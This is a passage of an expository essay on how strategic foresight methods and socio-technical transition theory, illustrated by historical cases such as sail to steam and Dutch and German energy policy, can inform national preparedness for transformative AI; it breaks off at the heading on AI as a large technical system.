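# Strategic foresight and transition theory in preparing for transformative AI

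## Transformative AI, foresight and the meaning of preparedness

Strategic foresight is a set of structured methods for exploring possible futures to improve present decisions. Transition theory studies how a society replaces or deeply reorganises an established socio-technical system, meaning a technology together with the rules, firms, infrastructure, skills and habits that make it work. Both fields predate the current interest in artificial intelligence, and researchers and governments now draw on them to ask how a country could prepare for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society are broad and practically irreversible, whether or not it matches human intelligence in every respect. The answer depends a good deal on how "transformative" and "prepared" are defined, and the literature uses both words in several ways.

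### Levels of transformation

Holden Karnofsky, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found this definition too vague for planning. They concluded that earlier technological upheavals had all brought practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources. Electricity qualifies because removing it now would disrupt health care and trade so badly that many people would very likely die. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish three levels of such change by its breadth (how many parts of life it reaches) and extremity (how large it is for its time).

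Narrowly transformative AI would irreversibly change one domain, such as warfare or education. Nuclear weapons, for example, permanently changed the great powers' calculations about war, while nuclear technology had much less effect on the rest of the economy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that AI-driven surveillance or drone swarms could transform a domain in this way without further technical advances.

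The term "transformative AI", without an adverb, refers to AI that would affect most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. One sign of it would be a widespread rise in economic productivity.

Radically transformative AI would shift the measures of human progress that historians track, such as economic output and physical health, as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expected it to come, if at all, from systems able to do most economically relevant work, whether as one general intelligence or as many separate services.

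Karnofsky's definition belongs to the radical level, while the broader definition given at the start begins one level lower. Convergence Analysis, a research group that builds AI scenarios, also chose the lower threshold, which it describes as significant and irreversible change that affects all of society. Two people who agree that transformative AI is coming can therefore mean events as different as the spread of electric power and the start of industrial growth.

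Transformations also need not progress through the levels in order. Nuclear weapons did not develop into a broader transformation, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone allow that a radical change could arrive without a smaller one first as a warning. If so, a government that waits for a narrow transformation before preparing for a broad one may wait too long.

The scheme has a practical weakness. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out that definitions based on social impact may only be possible to apply in retrospect, after a technology has spread through the economy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone try to avoid this by classifying AI according to its *potential* for change, but the label then depends on a judgement about the future. The scheme is useful for organising a discussion, but a law that took effect when AI became "transformative" would probably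 take effect late.

### Capability, deployment and societal change

A second common confusion is to treat three stages of AI progress as one event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates them. A capability exists when some system first has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment follows when people integrate that capability into widely used products or ways of working. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become measurable on a large scale. The report is useful here for these distinctions, since it reviews published work and adds no experiments. Language models drafted most of its text, under human direction and checking.

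Some forecasts that seem to conflict are about different stages. Computer scientists usually predict capabilities, while economists usually predict economic effects. A researcher who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. AGI here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The stages also call for different responses. Sarma and colleagues advise that safety and security measures should respond to capabilities, because a dangerous capability can do harm before many people have access to it. Labour and education policy, on their account, can respond to observed economic effects, which leave more time to adjust.

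How much more time is uncertain. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but that figure counts people who tried a product and does not by itself show that firms will reorganise quickly. Both Sarma and colleagues and Convergence Analysis consider that sufficiently capable AI might speed its own spread. This is a further reason to doubt the old lag, since adoption by people and firms would then no longer set the pace.

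Policy advice changes with these assumptions. Sarma and colleagues cite a series of exercises in 2024 in which participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

### Forecasts, scenarios and deep uncertainty

A forecast states what will happen or when, usually with a probability. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, normally without a probability, that planners use to test their plans. *The Futures Toolkit* (UK Government Office for Science, 2024) distinguishes the two by their assumptions. Most forecasting models project past trends forward. Analysts can vary the inputs to get high, middle and low results, but the models still assume that the system will keep working as it does now, whereas scenarios allow for the system itself to change.

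The Channel Tunnel shows how forecasting can fail. Before it opened in 1994, several studies forecast how many rail passengers would use it. Most did not account for the price cuts ferry companies would make in response, or for low-cost airlines, and twenty years later passenger numbers had still not reached the forecasts. Better statistics on existing traffic would not have helped much. A scenario in which flying became very cheap would have shown investors how exposed they were, even though it would not have improved the estimate of passenger numbers.

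Since Frank Knight's work of 1921, economists have used "risk" to mean uncertainty that can be calculated because the possible outcomes and their rough probabilities are known. Uncertainty is deep when experts cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model or the range of outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* adds disagreement over how to value the outcomes to this definition, which matters for AI because people differ on whether, for example, automating most jobs would be a disaster or a liberation.

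Experts disagree widely about AI even when the question is precise. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues report, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous open question in mathematics) by 2040 at 81 per cent, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent. A ministry would have found little guidance in the survey on how urgently to prepare for such systems.

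Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest treating forecasts of AGI much as defence planners treat forecasts of a war over Taiwan. The planners may disagree about how likely such a war is, but they prepare a response without waiting for agreement. They ask whether the event is plausible, how much it would matter and how hard it would be to handle. Forecasts still help planners decide which scenarios deserve attention first, because trends in computing power, for example, have some predictive value.

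### The main foresight methods

The Government Office for Science groups its methods by the question they help answer, and two of them help identify what is changing. *Horizon scanning* is the systematic search for early signs of change, including weak signals that look like noise until someone connects them. *Delphi* is a survey of experts in rounds. Between rounds, the experts see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

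*Scenarios* describe what the changes could mean. Practitioners often build them on two critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly to the outcome and are very hard to predict. The same office's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) gives an example that combines the UK's position in innovation (leader or follower) with the openness of nations (open or closed) to give four possible worlds.

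*Backcasting* helps people decide what to do by starting from a desired future and working backwards to the steps that would lead to it. A *policy stress test* checks how an existing or proposed policy would perform in each of several scenarios. It can reveal a robust option, one that performs acceptably across many scenarios even if it is the best in none. *Simulation games*, which are not among the toolkit's twelve methods, put people in the roles of decision-makers who must act on incomplete information while a crisis unfolds.

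These methods were developed for subjects that change more slowly than AI. The toolkit recommends looking ten, twenty or more years ahead, and it allows several months for the full process of agreeing on a preferred future. Sarma and colleagues record that four leading AI laboratories each released a major new model between 17 November and 11 December 2025. They judge that even annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. A scenario exercise does not go out of date with every release, because it does not depend on a particular model, but a Delphi panel that takes half a year to report on what AI can do is more likely to produce outdated findings.

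### Four meanings of "prepared"

Preparedness is broadly the ability, built in advance, to prevent, withstand, respond to and adapt to a disruptive change. People who call a country prepared tend to mean only one part of this.

In its simplest sense, preparedness means that the country has a plan. It has thought about the event, written down who does what, and perhaps rehearsed it. Many current preparations for AI are plans of this kind or depend on them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) lists updated national risk registers and incident-response plans among these preparations, and calls the general approach "predict-then-act", in which officials rank threats by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. The paper objects that even the most probable scenario is unlikely to arrive as predicted, if at all, and that what a government builds for one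 scenario rarely works well in another.

Preparedness can also mean having specific response capabilities, such as trained staff, stockpiles, or a team that can shut down a compromised network at night. The United Nations disaster-risk office, UNDRR, defines it similarly, as the "knowledge and capacities" to anticipate, respond to and recover from disasters. UNDRR counts contingency planning as one activity within preparedness, so a plan alone is not enough. However, its definition covers "likely, imminent or current disasters" and assumes a sound analysis of the risks, which nobody has under deep uncertainty. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* also emphasizes capabilities but does not assume such an analysis. It proposes that governments choose capabilities that remain useful across many possible futures.

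On another view, a country is prepared when it has sound public finances, reliable institutions, an educated population and working infrastructure, because these general strengths let it withstand almost any kind of shock. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) calls the opposite condition vulnerability, meaning the underlying features of a society that make it more susceptible to harm. National indices try to measure these features.

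Finally, a country may be prepared because it can adapt, noticing when its assumptions have failed and changing its rules, budgets or institutions in time. Sarma and colleagues give this the most weight for AI, arguing that even sound static investments will not be enough if development speeds up more than planners expected.

The four often do not occur together. Suppose that, over eighteen months, firms in a rich country hand most of their bookkeeping, claims handling and customer support to AI agents. The country has a plan, but its national skills strategy assumes gradual automation and offers retraining over ten years. Its employment service can take on 20,000 new claimants a month, but 100,000 arrive. General conditions are excellent, since the state can borrow cheaply and most adults are well educated. However, that education has put an unusually large share of them in office jobs,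 so it raises both the country's score on a preparedness index and its exposure to this particular shock. The country is also slow to adapt, because the labour ministry receives reliable job figures six months late and needs a new law to change who qualifies for support. If many firms stop recruiting, the young people they would have hired get nothing from a benefit that pays only those who have been laid off.

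This country is prepared in two senses and unprepared in the other two. A poorer neighbour with no AI strategy, but with weekly employment data and a minister who can extend benefits by decree, could respond sooner and then run out of money. The example also shows that the advice that labour policy can follow observed effects holds only if those effects build up over years and the government can see them. In a sudden shock, the government would have to do most of the useful work before it had clear figures.

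Adaptability is the most attractive of the four under deep uncertainty, but it has two drawbacks. An auditor can check whether a plan exists or how many claims an office can process in a week, but can hardly tell before a crisis whether a government will change course during one. Adaptation also depends on having the chance to correct a first response, so only prevention or an early response helps much against a change that is practically irreversible from the start.

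### The Collingridge dilemma and anticipatory governance

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the problem with acting early in technology policy. In the early stages of a technology, when society could still control it, too little is known about its harmful effects to justify the control. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that, in the later stages, people and institutions have adjusted their behaviour to the technology, and groups with an interest in its continuing obstruct any change. Transition theory addresses the same resistance in its multi-level perspective, which explains transitions by the interaction of new technologies, the established system and slow outside pressures.

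An American rule on computer exports shows how a legal definition fixed early can become outdated. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" in the 1990s, with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Progress in chips soon overtook that figure. Officials had to revise it six times within a decade, while the rule became less and less effective at keeping computing power from the country's adversaries. Legislators who now write a measure of computing power or a list of capabilities into AI law face the same problem with a technology that is changing faster.

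Anticipatory governance aims to escape the dilemma by building the ability to steer a technology before its effects are plain. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) defines it as a capacity spread through society to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". The approach took shape around the US National Nanotechnology Initiative. It combines foresight, public engagement and integration, in which scientists and engineers reflect on a technology's social role as part of their work. Critics asked what the public could contribute on nanotechnology when it knew almost nothing about the subject, and suspected that researchers who worked so closely with the field would come to share its overconfidence. The objection about public ignorance is weaker for AI, which a great many people already use. The worry about closeness applies more readily, because the companies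 that sell the most advanced systems hold much of the knowledge about them.

Governments have since taken up the idea. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, which science ministers welcomed in 2024, has five elements: values built into the innovation process, foresight and technology assessment, public engagement, adaptive regulation and international cooperation. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, saw it as a departure from the 1990s and 2000s, when governments left technological progress more to markets and scientists' curiosity.

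Collingridge's remedies went beyond better anticipation. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his argument. Collingridge wanted societies to favour corrigible technologies, meaning those whose mistakes people can find and correct at a tolerable cost. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure, and choosing designs that still work tolerably well when someone makes an error. None of this requires knowing what the technology will do. If a benefits office ran on a single company's AI model, a government following this advice would worry less about predicting the effects and more about whether the office could still pay people after switching the model off.

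## Historical case studies and transition theory

Transition theory began as an attempt to explain how societies have replaced established technologies despite everything that has developed around them. Its evidence is mostly historical case studies, in which researchers use histories and statistics to reconstruct how one system replaced another over several decades.

### The multi-level perspective

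The main framework in transition theory explains a transition by events at three levels. The *regime* is the set of rules that holds an established system together, including laws, technical standards, engineers' habits and shared ideas of what a good product looks like. *Niches* are small markets or subsidised projects in which a new technology can survive while it still performs too poorly or costs too much to compete. The *landscape* is everything outside the system that the people in it cannot change in the short run. Most of it changes slowly, as populations and cultural values do, but *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways* (Geels and Schot, 2007) also counts sudden shocks, such as wars and jumps in the oil price, as part of it.

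A regime normally changes in small, predictable steps. Besides the settled habits and vested interests behind Collingridge's dilemma, *Understanding Sustainability Transitions* (Wesche and Hendriks, 2026) points to firms' sunk investments in plant and the decades of practice that have made the old technology cheap and good. A transition becomes likely when a niche technology has improved enough by the time outside pressure or internal trouble weakens the regime. A good technology tends to stay in its niche while the regime is stable, and a weakened regime may recover before an alternative is ready.

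### From sail to steam

The best-known case is British shipping's change from sailing ships to steamships between 1780 and 1900, which Geels (2001) traced in *Technological transitions as evolutionary reconfiguration processes*. The 2002 journal version became one of the founding texts of the multi-level perspective.

In the late eighteenth century, many captains owned the one ship they sailed. They left port when the hold was full, arrived when the wind allowed, and often did not know whether a cargo would be waiting. A letter between London and America took about two months, so a merchant needed at least four months to react to a change in prices. Shipwrights built in wood and relied more on intuition than calculation. British law reinforced these habits, because protected colonial trade and the official method of measuring tonnage both favoured deep, slow hulls. Innovation was still possible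 within this regime. In 1818 four American traders founded the Black Ball Line, whose sailing ships left Liverpool and New York on fixed dates.

Steam power first took hold where sail was weakest. From 1807 Robert Fulton's *Clermont* carried passengers on the Hudson at about five miles an hour, along a route with poor winds, bad roads and cheap firewood on the banks. Steam tugs pulled sailing ships in and out of port, so steam first contributed to ocean shipping by making sail work better. Crossing oceans under steam was much harder because the engines burned so much coal that little room remained for cargo, paddle wheels came out of the water in heavy seas, and the weight of the machinery bent wooden hulls.

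In 1838 the British government began paying steamship companies to carry mail. The subsidy created a protected market in which speed and punctuality mattered more than cheap freight, and it let shipbuilders experiment. Some early iron ships capsized when launched, and the builders of one fleet kept theirs upright by cementing a wall of bricks into the bottom. By the early 1860s engineers had combined iron hulls, screw propellers and more efficient engines, each developed separately, in one design.

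Events outside shipping did most to open the regime. The Irish famine of 1845–49, the revolutions of 1848 and the gold rushes sent millions of people overseas. Rich passengers chose steam for its speed and comfort. Poor emigrants went by sail until the 1850s, when they began to take steamers after the *City of Glasgow* showed that carrying them could be profitable. The share of European emigrants who travelled by steamer rose from 45 per cent in 1863 to 81 per cent in 1866.

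Freight shifted to steam more slowly. Compound engines, which use the same steam twice, saved enough coal for steamers to enter the China tea trade in 1866. The Suez Canal, which opened three years later, shortened the route to Asia but was of little use to sailing ships because its winds were light and variable. Steamships made up 16.6 per cent of British registered tonnage in 1869, 31.3 per cent in 1874 and 51 per cent in 1883.

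Owners of sailing ships defended themselves rather well against steamships. Labour-saving gear let them sail with about 30 per cent of their former crew, and better charts of winds and currents cut the passage to Australia from 125 days to 92. They also moved into bulk cargoes such as wheat and guano, for which low cost mattered more than speed. These measures kept sail dominant for more than a decade after 1870. Historians call this late improvement of a threatened technology the sailing-ship effect.

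Much of the surrounding system changed after the ships did. Britain spent an estimated £159 million on port facilities between 1850 and 1914, and a worldwide network of coaling stations developed. Joint-stock companies raised the capital for whole fleets, and their head offices directed ships by telegraph. Shipbuilding became a branch of heavy engineering and moved to the Clyde and the north-east of England.

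In 1850, after four decades of commercial use, steamships made up only 4.7 per cent of shipping tonnage, so an official looking at the figures would have had little reason to expect steam to take over. Better knowledge of engines would have helped only partly, because the timing also depended on the Irish famine and the Suez Canal.

### Four pathways

One case cannot show that all transitions follow the same path. Critics objected that the framework described every transition as growing upwards from a niche, and Geels and Schot replied with a typology of four pathways. The pathways differ in whether the new technology is ready when the pressure comes, and whether it competes with the existing system or fits into it. The size and suddenness of the pressure also matter. Geels and Schot treat a technology as ready when it has a dominant design, the backing of powerful organisations, improving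 price and performance with further improvement expected, and more than about 5 per cent of the market.

| Pathway | Outside pressure | New technology | Established organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Moderate | Not ready | Change direction and survive |
| De-alignment and re-alignment | Large, sudden and on many fronts | Not ready; several options compete until one wins | Lose faith in the old system |
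| Technological substitution | Strong | Ready, and a competitor | Defend themselves, and newcomers often displace them |
| Reconfiguration | Present, but secondary | Ready as components that fit in | Adopt the components and survive, while the system's basic structure changes |

"Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways" uses steamships as an example of substitution and the Dutch move from cesspools to sewers as an example of transformation. Doctors found links between filth and infectious disease in the 1850s, but city governments wanted to keep taxes low for the roughly 15 per cent of the population who could vote. A wider electorate, germ theory and a popular movement for cleanliness gradually changed their minds. The Hague introduced sewers in 1893 and Amsterdam in 1914. City authorities stayed in charge throughout, and they already understood bricks, pipes and pumps. The change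 was orderly but took some sixty years, during which townspeople kept catching the diseases the doctors had warned about.

American factories followed the reconfiguration pathway. From the 1850s their owners adopted machine tools, conveyors and electric motors separately, each to solve a local problem. In a factory with a steam engine, the machines had to stand along the shafts that carried the power. Once each machine had its own motor, engineers could arrange the floor by the order of the work. Ford's assembly line of 1913 combined elements that already existed.

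De-alignment is the most confusing pathway to live through. In American cities in the 1890s, manure, longer journeys and the cost of keeping thousands of horses undermined confidence in horse-drawn transport before anyone knew what would replace it. People adopted electric trams, bicycles and three kinds of car. In 1900 Americans bought 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 petrol cars. In 1905 petrol cars made up 18,699 of the 21,692 sold, so a city that had planned its streets around the best-selling type in 1900 would have chosen the wrong type.

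### Transition management and the Dutch energy programme

If a transition needs both a ready technology and a regime open to it, a government might try to create both conditions deliberately. Jan Rotmans, René Kemp and Marjolein van Asselt proposed this in 2001 as "transition management", and Derk Loorbach later developed it into a repeating cycle.

The cycle starts with a small group of innovators from business, government, research and civil society. The organisers choose them for their ideas, not as delegates of their employers. The group agrees on what the problem is and on a vision for a generation ahead, then uses backcasting to find several possible routes. Next come experiments, which are real projects that each test a step on one of the routes. The participants monitor the experiments, use what they learn to revise the vision and the routes, and begin again. The government supports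 several technologies rather than picking a winner at the start, and expects to drop some, much as Collingridge advised.

The Dutch government adopted the idea in its 2001 national environmental plan and tested it mainly in energy. The Ministry of Economic Affairs set up platforms on subjects such as gas, transport, buildings and greenhouses, where companies, researchers and officials drew up routes and proposed experiments. The programme brought several ministries into a joint office and gave people who had rarely worked together a common plan. Sorrell (2017), in *Explaining Sociotechnical Transitions*, counts the Netherlands as an early success in getting policymakers to adopt the theory.

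The Dutch energy transition programme had little effect on the energy system. In 2010 renewables still supplied only about 4 per cent of the energy the Dutch consumed. Florian Kern and Adrian Smith, who studied the programme in 2008, warned that established energy companies might capture it, and the head of Shell's Dutch business chaired its task force. Meanwhile, the government made ordinary energy policy separately from the programme. In 2006 the ministry running the programme abruptly closed its main subsidy for new renewable power projects, and the government later allowed utilities to build new coal plants. The cabinet that took office in 2010 ended the programme.

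Germany had no comparable programme and moved faster. According to Wesche and Hendriks, in 1990, while the government was preoccupied with reunification, parliament passed a law that obliged utilities to buy renewable electricity at 90 per cent of the retail price. Few people expected the law to have much effect. In 1994 Angela Merkel, then environment minister, thought it unlikely that renewables would ever exceed 4 per cent of German electricity. Their share reached 15.9 per cent in 2009 and 44.6 per cent in 2022. Farmers, households and turbine makers who earned money under the law helped to defeat an attempt to cut the payments in 1997.

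The two countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to be conclusive; notably, the Dutch had a very large gas field. Still, it suggests that a reliable income for newcomers can do more to open a regime than a vision negotiated with the companies already in it.

### What an assessor would look for

Transition theory implies that preparedness depends partly on the condition of the system under pressure, so two governments with equally good plans may face quite different transitions.

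An assessor using the theory would first ask whether there would be a tested replacement if the present system began to fail next year, or only several promising ideas. Geels and Schot's four signs of readiness serve as a rough checklist, and public data often cover at least price and market share. If no replacement is ready, a severe shock is likely to lead to a long period in which options compete and schools and hospitals have to buy equipment without knowing which type will last.

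When established firms hold a large share of the old market but a tiny share of the new one, it is a measurable sign that any change will be disorderly for them and for anyone who relies on them. By 2004 four utilities held 90 per cent of Germany's wholesale electricity market, yet in 2010 utilities of this kind produced only 6.5 per cent of the country's renewable power. In between, the four invested in new coal and gas plants, which lost much of their value as renewables spread and the financial crisis reduced demand.

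Supporting infrastructure can be the slowest part of a transition. Steamers came late to the Australian route because it had few suitable places for coaling stations. Such delays give people time to adjust, but they also prevent a government from hurrying the new system into place after the old one has failed.

Growing markets give displaced firms other business to move into. Seaborne trade increased sevenfold between 1840 and 1887, so owners of sailing ships who lost the passenger business could still carry wheat. Builders of wooden ships had no similar alternative. An assessor would therefore ask which markets displaced firms and workers could move into, and whether those markets are growing.

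Finally, the pressure itself may be hard to judge. Geels and Schot describe pressure that builds slowly and eventually becomes severe, but that people at first mistake for a moderate problem. People start with small adjustments, adopt new components as the problem worsens, and lose faith in the existing system only when these also fail. A review after the first stage would find that the system was coping. Geels and Schot thought climate change might push energy and transport through this sequence.

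The history of Dutch sewers shows that an orderly transition can still be a bad one. Strong incumbents keep services running during a change, but they can also delay a change that other people urgently need. A sensible assessment would record both the risk of disorder and the harm from delay.

### How fast transitions go

The time available to prepare depends on how long transitions take, and energy researchers disagree about this. The traditional view is that they are slow. Coal took about sixty years to grow to half of the world's energy supply. Roger Fouquet estimated an average of around 95 years from the invention of a key technology to an 80 per cent share of energy use.

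In 2016 Benjamin Sovacool, an energy-policy researcher, collected cases of much faster transitions. Indonesian households switched from kerosene to bottled gas for cooking in about three years. Brazilian drivers took up cars that run on either petrol or ethanol in about one year, and Dutch households and firms adopted natural gas in ten. Most of these durations measure the time a technology took to grow from 1 to 25 per cent of its market. Ontario phased out coal power within eleven years, closing plants that had supplied a quarter of its electricity.

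Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, replied that Sovacool had compared two different kinds of event. The slow cases were transformations of whole energy systems, with new fuels, infrastructure and uses. The fast ones were mostly substitutions in a single country, using technology that already worked. Indonesian families, for example, needed a new stove and a gas cylinder, both of which already existed. Brazil had been building up its ethanol industry since the 1970s, long before the cars that made the change look quick.

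The choice of percentages makes only a modest difference to the measured length of a transition. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped logistic curve, on which the market share at time *t* is 1/(1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *t*₀))), where *b* sets the speed and *t*₀ is when the share reaches half. On this curve, growth from 1 to 25 per cent takes 3.5/*b* years. Growth from 10 to 90 per cent, another common measure, takes 4.4/*b* years, about a quarter longer. Most of the gap between ten years and ninety-five must therefore come from when the count starts and how large a system it covers.

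Geels's steamship figures give the same range within a single transition, all of them correct but based on different measures or starting dates. Steam rose from 45 to 81 per cent of emigrant traffic in three years. It rose from 16.6 to 51 per cent of British tonnage in fourteen years, and from 4.7 to 51 per cent in thirty-three. Steam took seventy-six years from the *Clermont* to reach half the fleet.

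In *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions*, Sovacool and Geels answered the critics by asking analysts to state which part of the system they mean and at what scale. They also argued for studying what speeds up diffusion, such as a rapid fall in cost. In conference slides, Sovacool (2021) still treated the definition of an energy transition as open, asking whether it is a change of fuel, of the devices that use it, or of the economic and regulatory system.

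Grubler and colleagues have the better argument about how to compare transitions, but both kinds of duration are useful for preparedness. The long early period is the time a country has to notice a technology and build up options, while the steep part of the curve is the time workers and firms have to adjust. A planner would therefore be wrong to promise dockworkers ninety-five years to adjust, or to conclude from the Indonesian stoves that countries get only three years' notice of a transition.

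### Weaknesses of the method

The historical cases are a biased sample because researchers chose them for having ended in a transition. Sorrell lists steamships, jet aircraft, cars, intensive pig farming and electric power in factories as typical of the past transitions in the literature. Estimating how often a ready technology and a regime under pressure produce a transition would also require cases where both were present and little changed. Sorrell found that most studies examine a single case, using secondary sources and making little comparison with other cases.

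Hindsight also affects what counts as pressure on a regime. In the standard account, mass emigration was the shock that opened shipping to steam, but Geels also reports that poor emigrants provided most of the sailing packets' income in the 1840s. An observer at the time could reasonably have concluded that emigration supported the sailing-ship regime.

Analysts also choose where to draw a regime's boundaries. A switch from coal to gas is a transition if the system is coal-fired electricity, but only a change of input if the system is the whole electricity supply. The pathways also overlap. Geels and Schot acknowledge that their car example mixes de-alignment with two successive substitutions, and that their sewer example has elements of substitution. Two of the four examples they chose to illustrate the typology are therefore mixtures, so it will not classify unfinished cases very reliably.

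Transition research gives too little attention to power and to the people who lose out. The steamship study covers tonnage, engines and companies in detail but treats the sailors who lost their jobs mainly as a cost saving. Stirling (2018) objects to the "eagle-eye" view, which makes incumbents look like one identifiable block. Stirling argues that their power is often more pervasive and more entangled with the rest of society than this view suggests, so a narrow policy may not reach it.

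*The multi-level perspective on sustainability transitions* (Geels, 2011) answers seven criticisms of the framework. Its reply to the charge of bottom-up bias succeeds, because established organisations carry out most of the change in two of the four pathways. Its reply to sociologists who reject the idea that society has levels also succeeds. Geels treats the levels as degrees of stability, which don't require a hierarchy, and the dispute makes little difference to how the theory is used in practice.

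Geels partly answers the complaint that the framework neglects agency (what people and groups choose to do) by holding that social groups enact every development in it. That is true of the better case studies, and the German one includes a great deal of lobbying and protest. But the framework allows analysts to examine power without requiring them to, and *Socio-technical transitions to sustainability* (Geels, 2019) still listed politics and power among the subjects that later work had needed to develop.

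Critics call regimes vague, and the answer is that analysts must first define their object of study and then apply the levels to it. This is sound advice, but two analysts can still define the object differently. Researchers have since clarified the concept of a regime by separating the tangible system from the rules that govern it. Geels also accepted that the landscape had become a catch-all for leftover causes. Sorting landscape pressures by speed and size helps, but analysts still identify them in hindsight.

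The remaining two answers, on explanatory style and on methodology, are the weakest for anyone who wants to prepare. Geels defends explaining transitions by the sequence and timing of events rather than by measured variables, and he defends case studies because transitions are rare, long and complex. Both are reasonable ways to write history, but neither defence gives a reason not to compare cases more systematically or test the theory against a rival. In 2017 Sorrell could still object that the framework's users preferred to make it more versatile by adding ideas from one theory after another. If the framework can accommodate any outcome, it gives a planner little reason to expect one over another.

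### Formal models of critical transitions

Other researchers try to state mathematically when a system will change its character. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) reviews eleven cases, from magnets and epidemics to lakes and energy systems. It shows that people often confuse abrupt, critical and irreversible changes, though these properties can occur separately. Water freezes abruptly, for example, but warming it reverses the change. Iron cooled through its critical temperature becomes magnetic continuously rather than abruptly. Physicists call that temperature critical because small disturbances there can affect the whole material.

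A bundle of fibres under a slowly growing load is an especially useful example for preparedness. Each fibre has its own breaking point and passes its load to the others when it breaks. If all the fibres are equally strong, the first few breaks can bring down the whole bundle without warning. If their strengths vary widely, damage builds up gradually and there is no single point of collapse. In the intermediate case, the bursts of breakage grow larger as collapse approaches, which an observer could use as a warning. Mark Granovetter's model of collective behaviour, in which each person joins in once enough others have done so, has the same structure.

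Steam advanced slowly in freight, where shipowners on different routes had reason to switch decades apart. Steamers could compete on voyages of about 500 miles around 1855, 3,000 miles by 1865 and 5,000 miles by 1875, but on the 13,500-mile voyage to San Francisco only around 1895. The Suez Canal made several Asian routes profitable for steam at almost the same time, and the steam share of the British fleet nearly doubled in five years.

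On this reasoning, an assessor should find out how similar a sector's organisations are. If a thousand firms have the same costs and the same supplier, replacing the old technology will become profitable for all of them at about the same time, so a flat adoption curve before then does not mean that adoption will stay slow.

The analogy has limits. The exact mathematics of critical points applies to systems with an effectively infinite number of parts. German utilities also saw the threat from renewables coming and lobbied against it, which fibres under load cannot do. Models that represent individual decisions might capture such behaviour, and Sorrell criticises transition researchers for rejecting them. An early simulation of this kind reproduced the changes from sail to steam and from carriages to cars, but its builders had to adapt the parameters and rules to each case. Like the historical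 studies, it therefore depended on knowing the outcome in advance.

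## Applying transition theory to AI

Transition theory is based mostly on cases in which one technology spread through one part of the economy, such as steam power in shipping. AI is entering many parts at once, so researchers who apply the theory to it first have to decide what kind of technology it is. Their answers lead to different views of how governments should prepare.

### AI as a system technology

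The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, an independent body that advises the Dutch government, made the most practical attempt. Its report, *Mission AI* (Prins, Sheikh and colleagues, 2021), groups AI with the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies, meaning that they spread through most of the economy, keep improving, and set off further innovation in the industries that use them. Prins and colleagues preferred the term "system technology" because they thought the economic literature dwelt on productivity figures, and they wanted to study how a technology and a society change each other.

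They found five tasks that societies had to carry out each time such a technology left the laboratory. The last column of the table rephrases the council's recommendations for each task as questions an assessor could ask.

| Task | Question it answers | Historical example | What an assessor could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demystification | What are we talking about? | Thomas Edison linked electricity with execution to discredit his rivals' technology | Do officials learn what AI can and cannot do? Is there a public register of the algorithms the state uses? |
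| Contextualisation | How will it work? | Cars needed paved roads, petrol stations and repair shops | Has the country chosen the fields where it wants AI to work, and trained and certified people for them? |
| Engagement | Who should be involved? | Electrocutions of workers in New York led to a movement for safer electricity | Can civil society groups examine AI systems? Do complaints reach the developers? |
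| Regulation | What framework is necessary? | Governments introduced driving licences and safety standards over businesses' protests | Do the rules deal with surveillance and the concentration of power as well as with single products? |
| Positioning | How should the country relate to others? | No country kept its lead in such a technology within its own borders | Does the country cooperate abroad, and can it defend itself against information warfare? |

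An eleventh recommendation, which belongs to no single task, is a coordination centre for AI policy with a direct link to political decision-making.

The scheme is a useful checklist for finding gaps in preparedness. More than 60 countries had published AI strategies by 2021. A strategy consisting of research grants and computing centres would cover part of the second task and part of the fifth, but none of the other three. The checklist also draws attention to supporting infrastructure, the equivalent of petrol stations for cars, which is easy to overlook when a new AI model is in the news.

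It can't show whether a country has done enough, because it sets no thresholds and doesn't weight the tasks. Its lessons also come from four technologies that succeeded and took decades to spread, so they offer little guidance on how quickly a government must finish.

The first task has aged worst. The council listed the idea that human-level AI is near as one of eight myths, citing a poll of scientists who thought it was some eighty years away. Experts now expect it much sooner. The council also dismissed the fear of malignant AI. A government that had trained its officials on this list in 2021 would now have to retrain them. An assessor should therefore ask how often a government revises its view of AI. The council's own advice on this holds up well. It wanted policy to aim explicitly at learning about AI, through small projects and quick evaluations instead of long plans for large systems.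 It cited the Dutch coronavirus app as a warning, because the government developed it quickly without seriously asking whether an app suited the problem, and it proved of little use.

### AI as a large technical system

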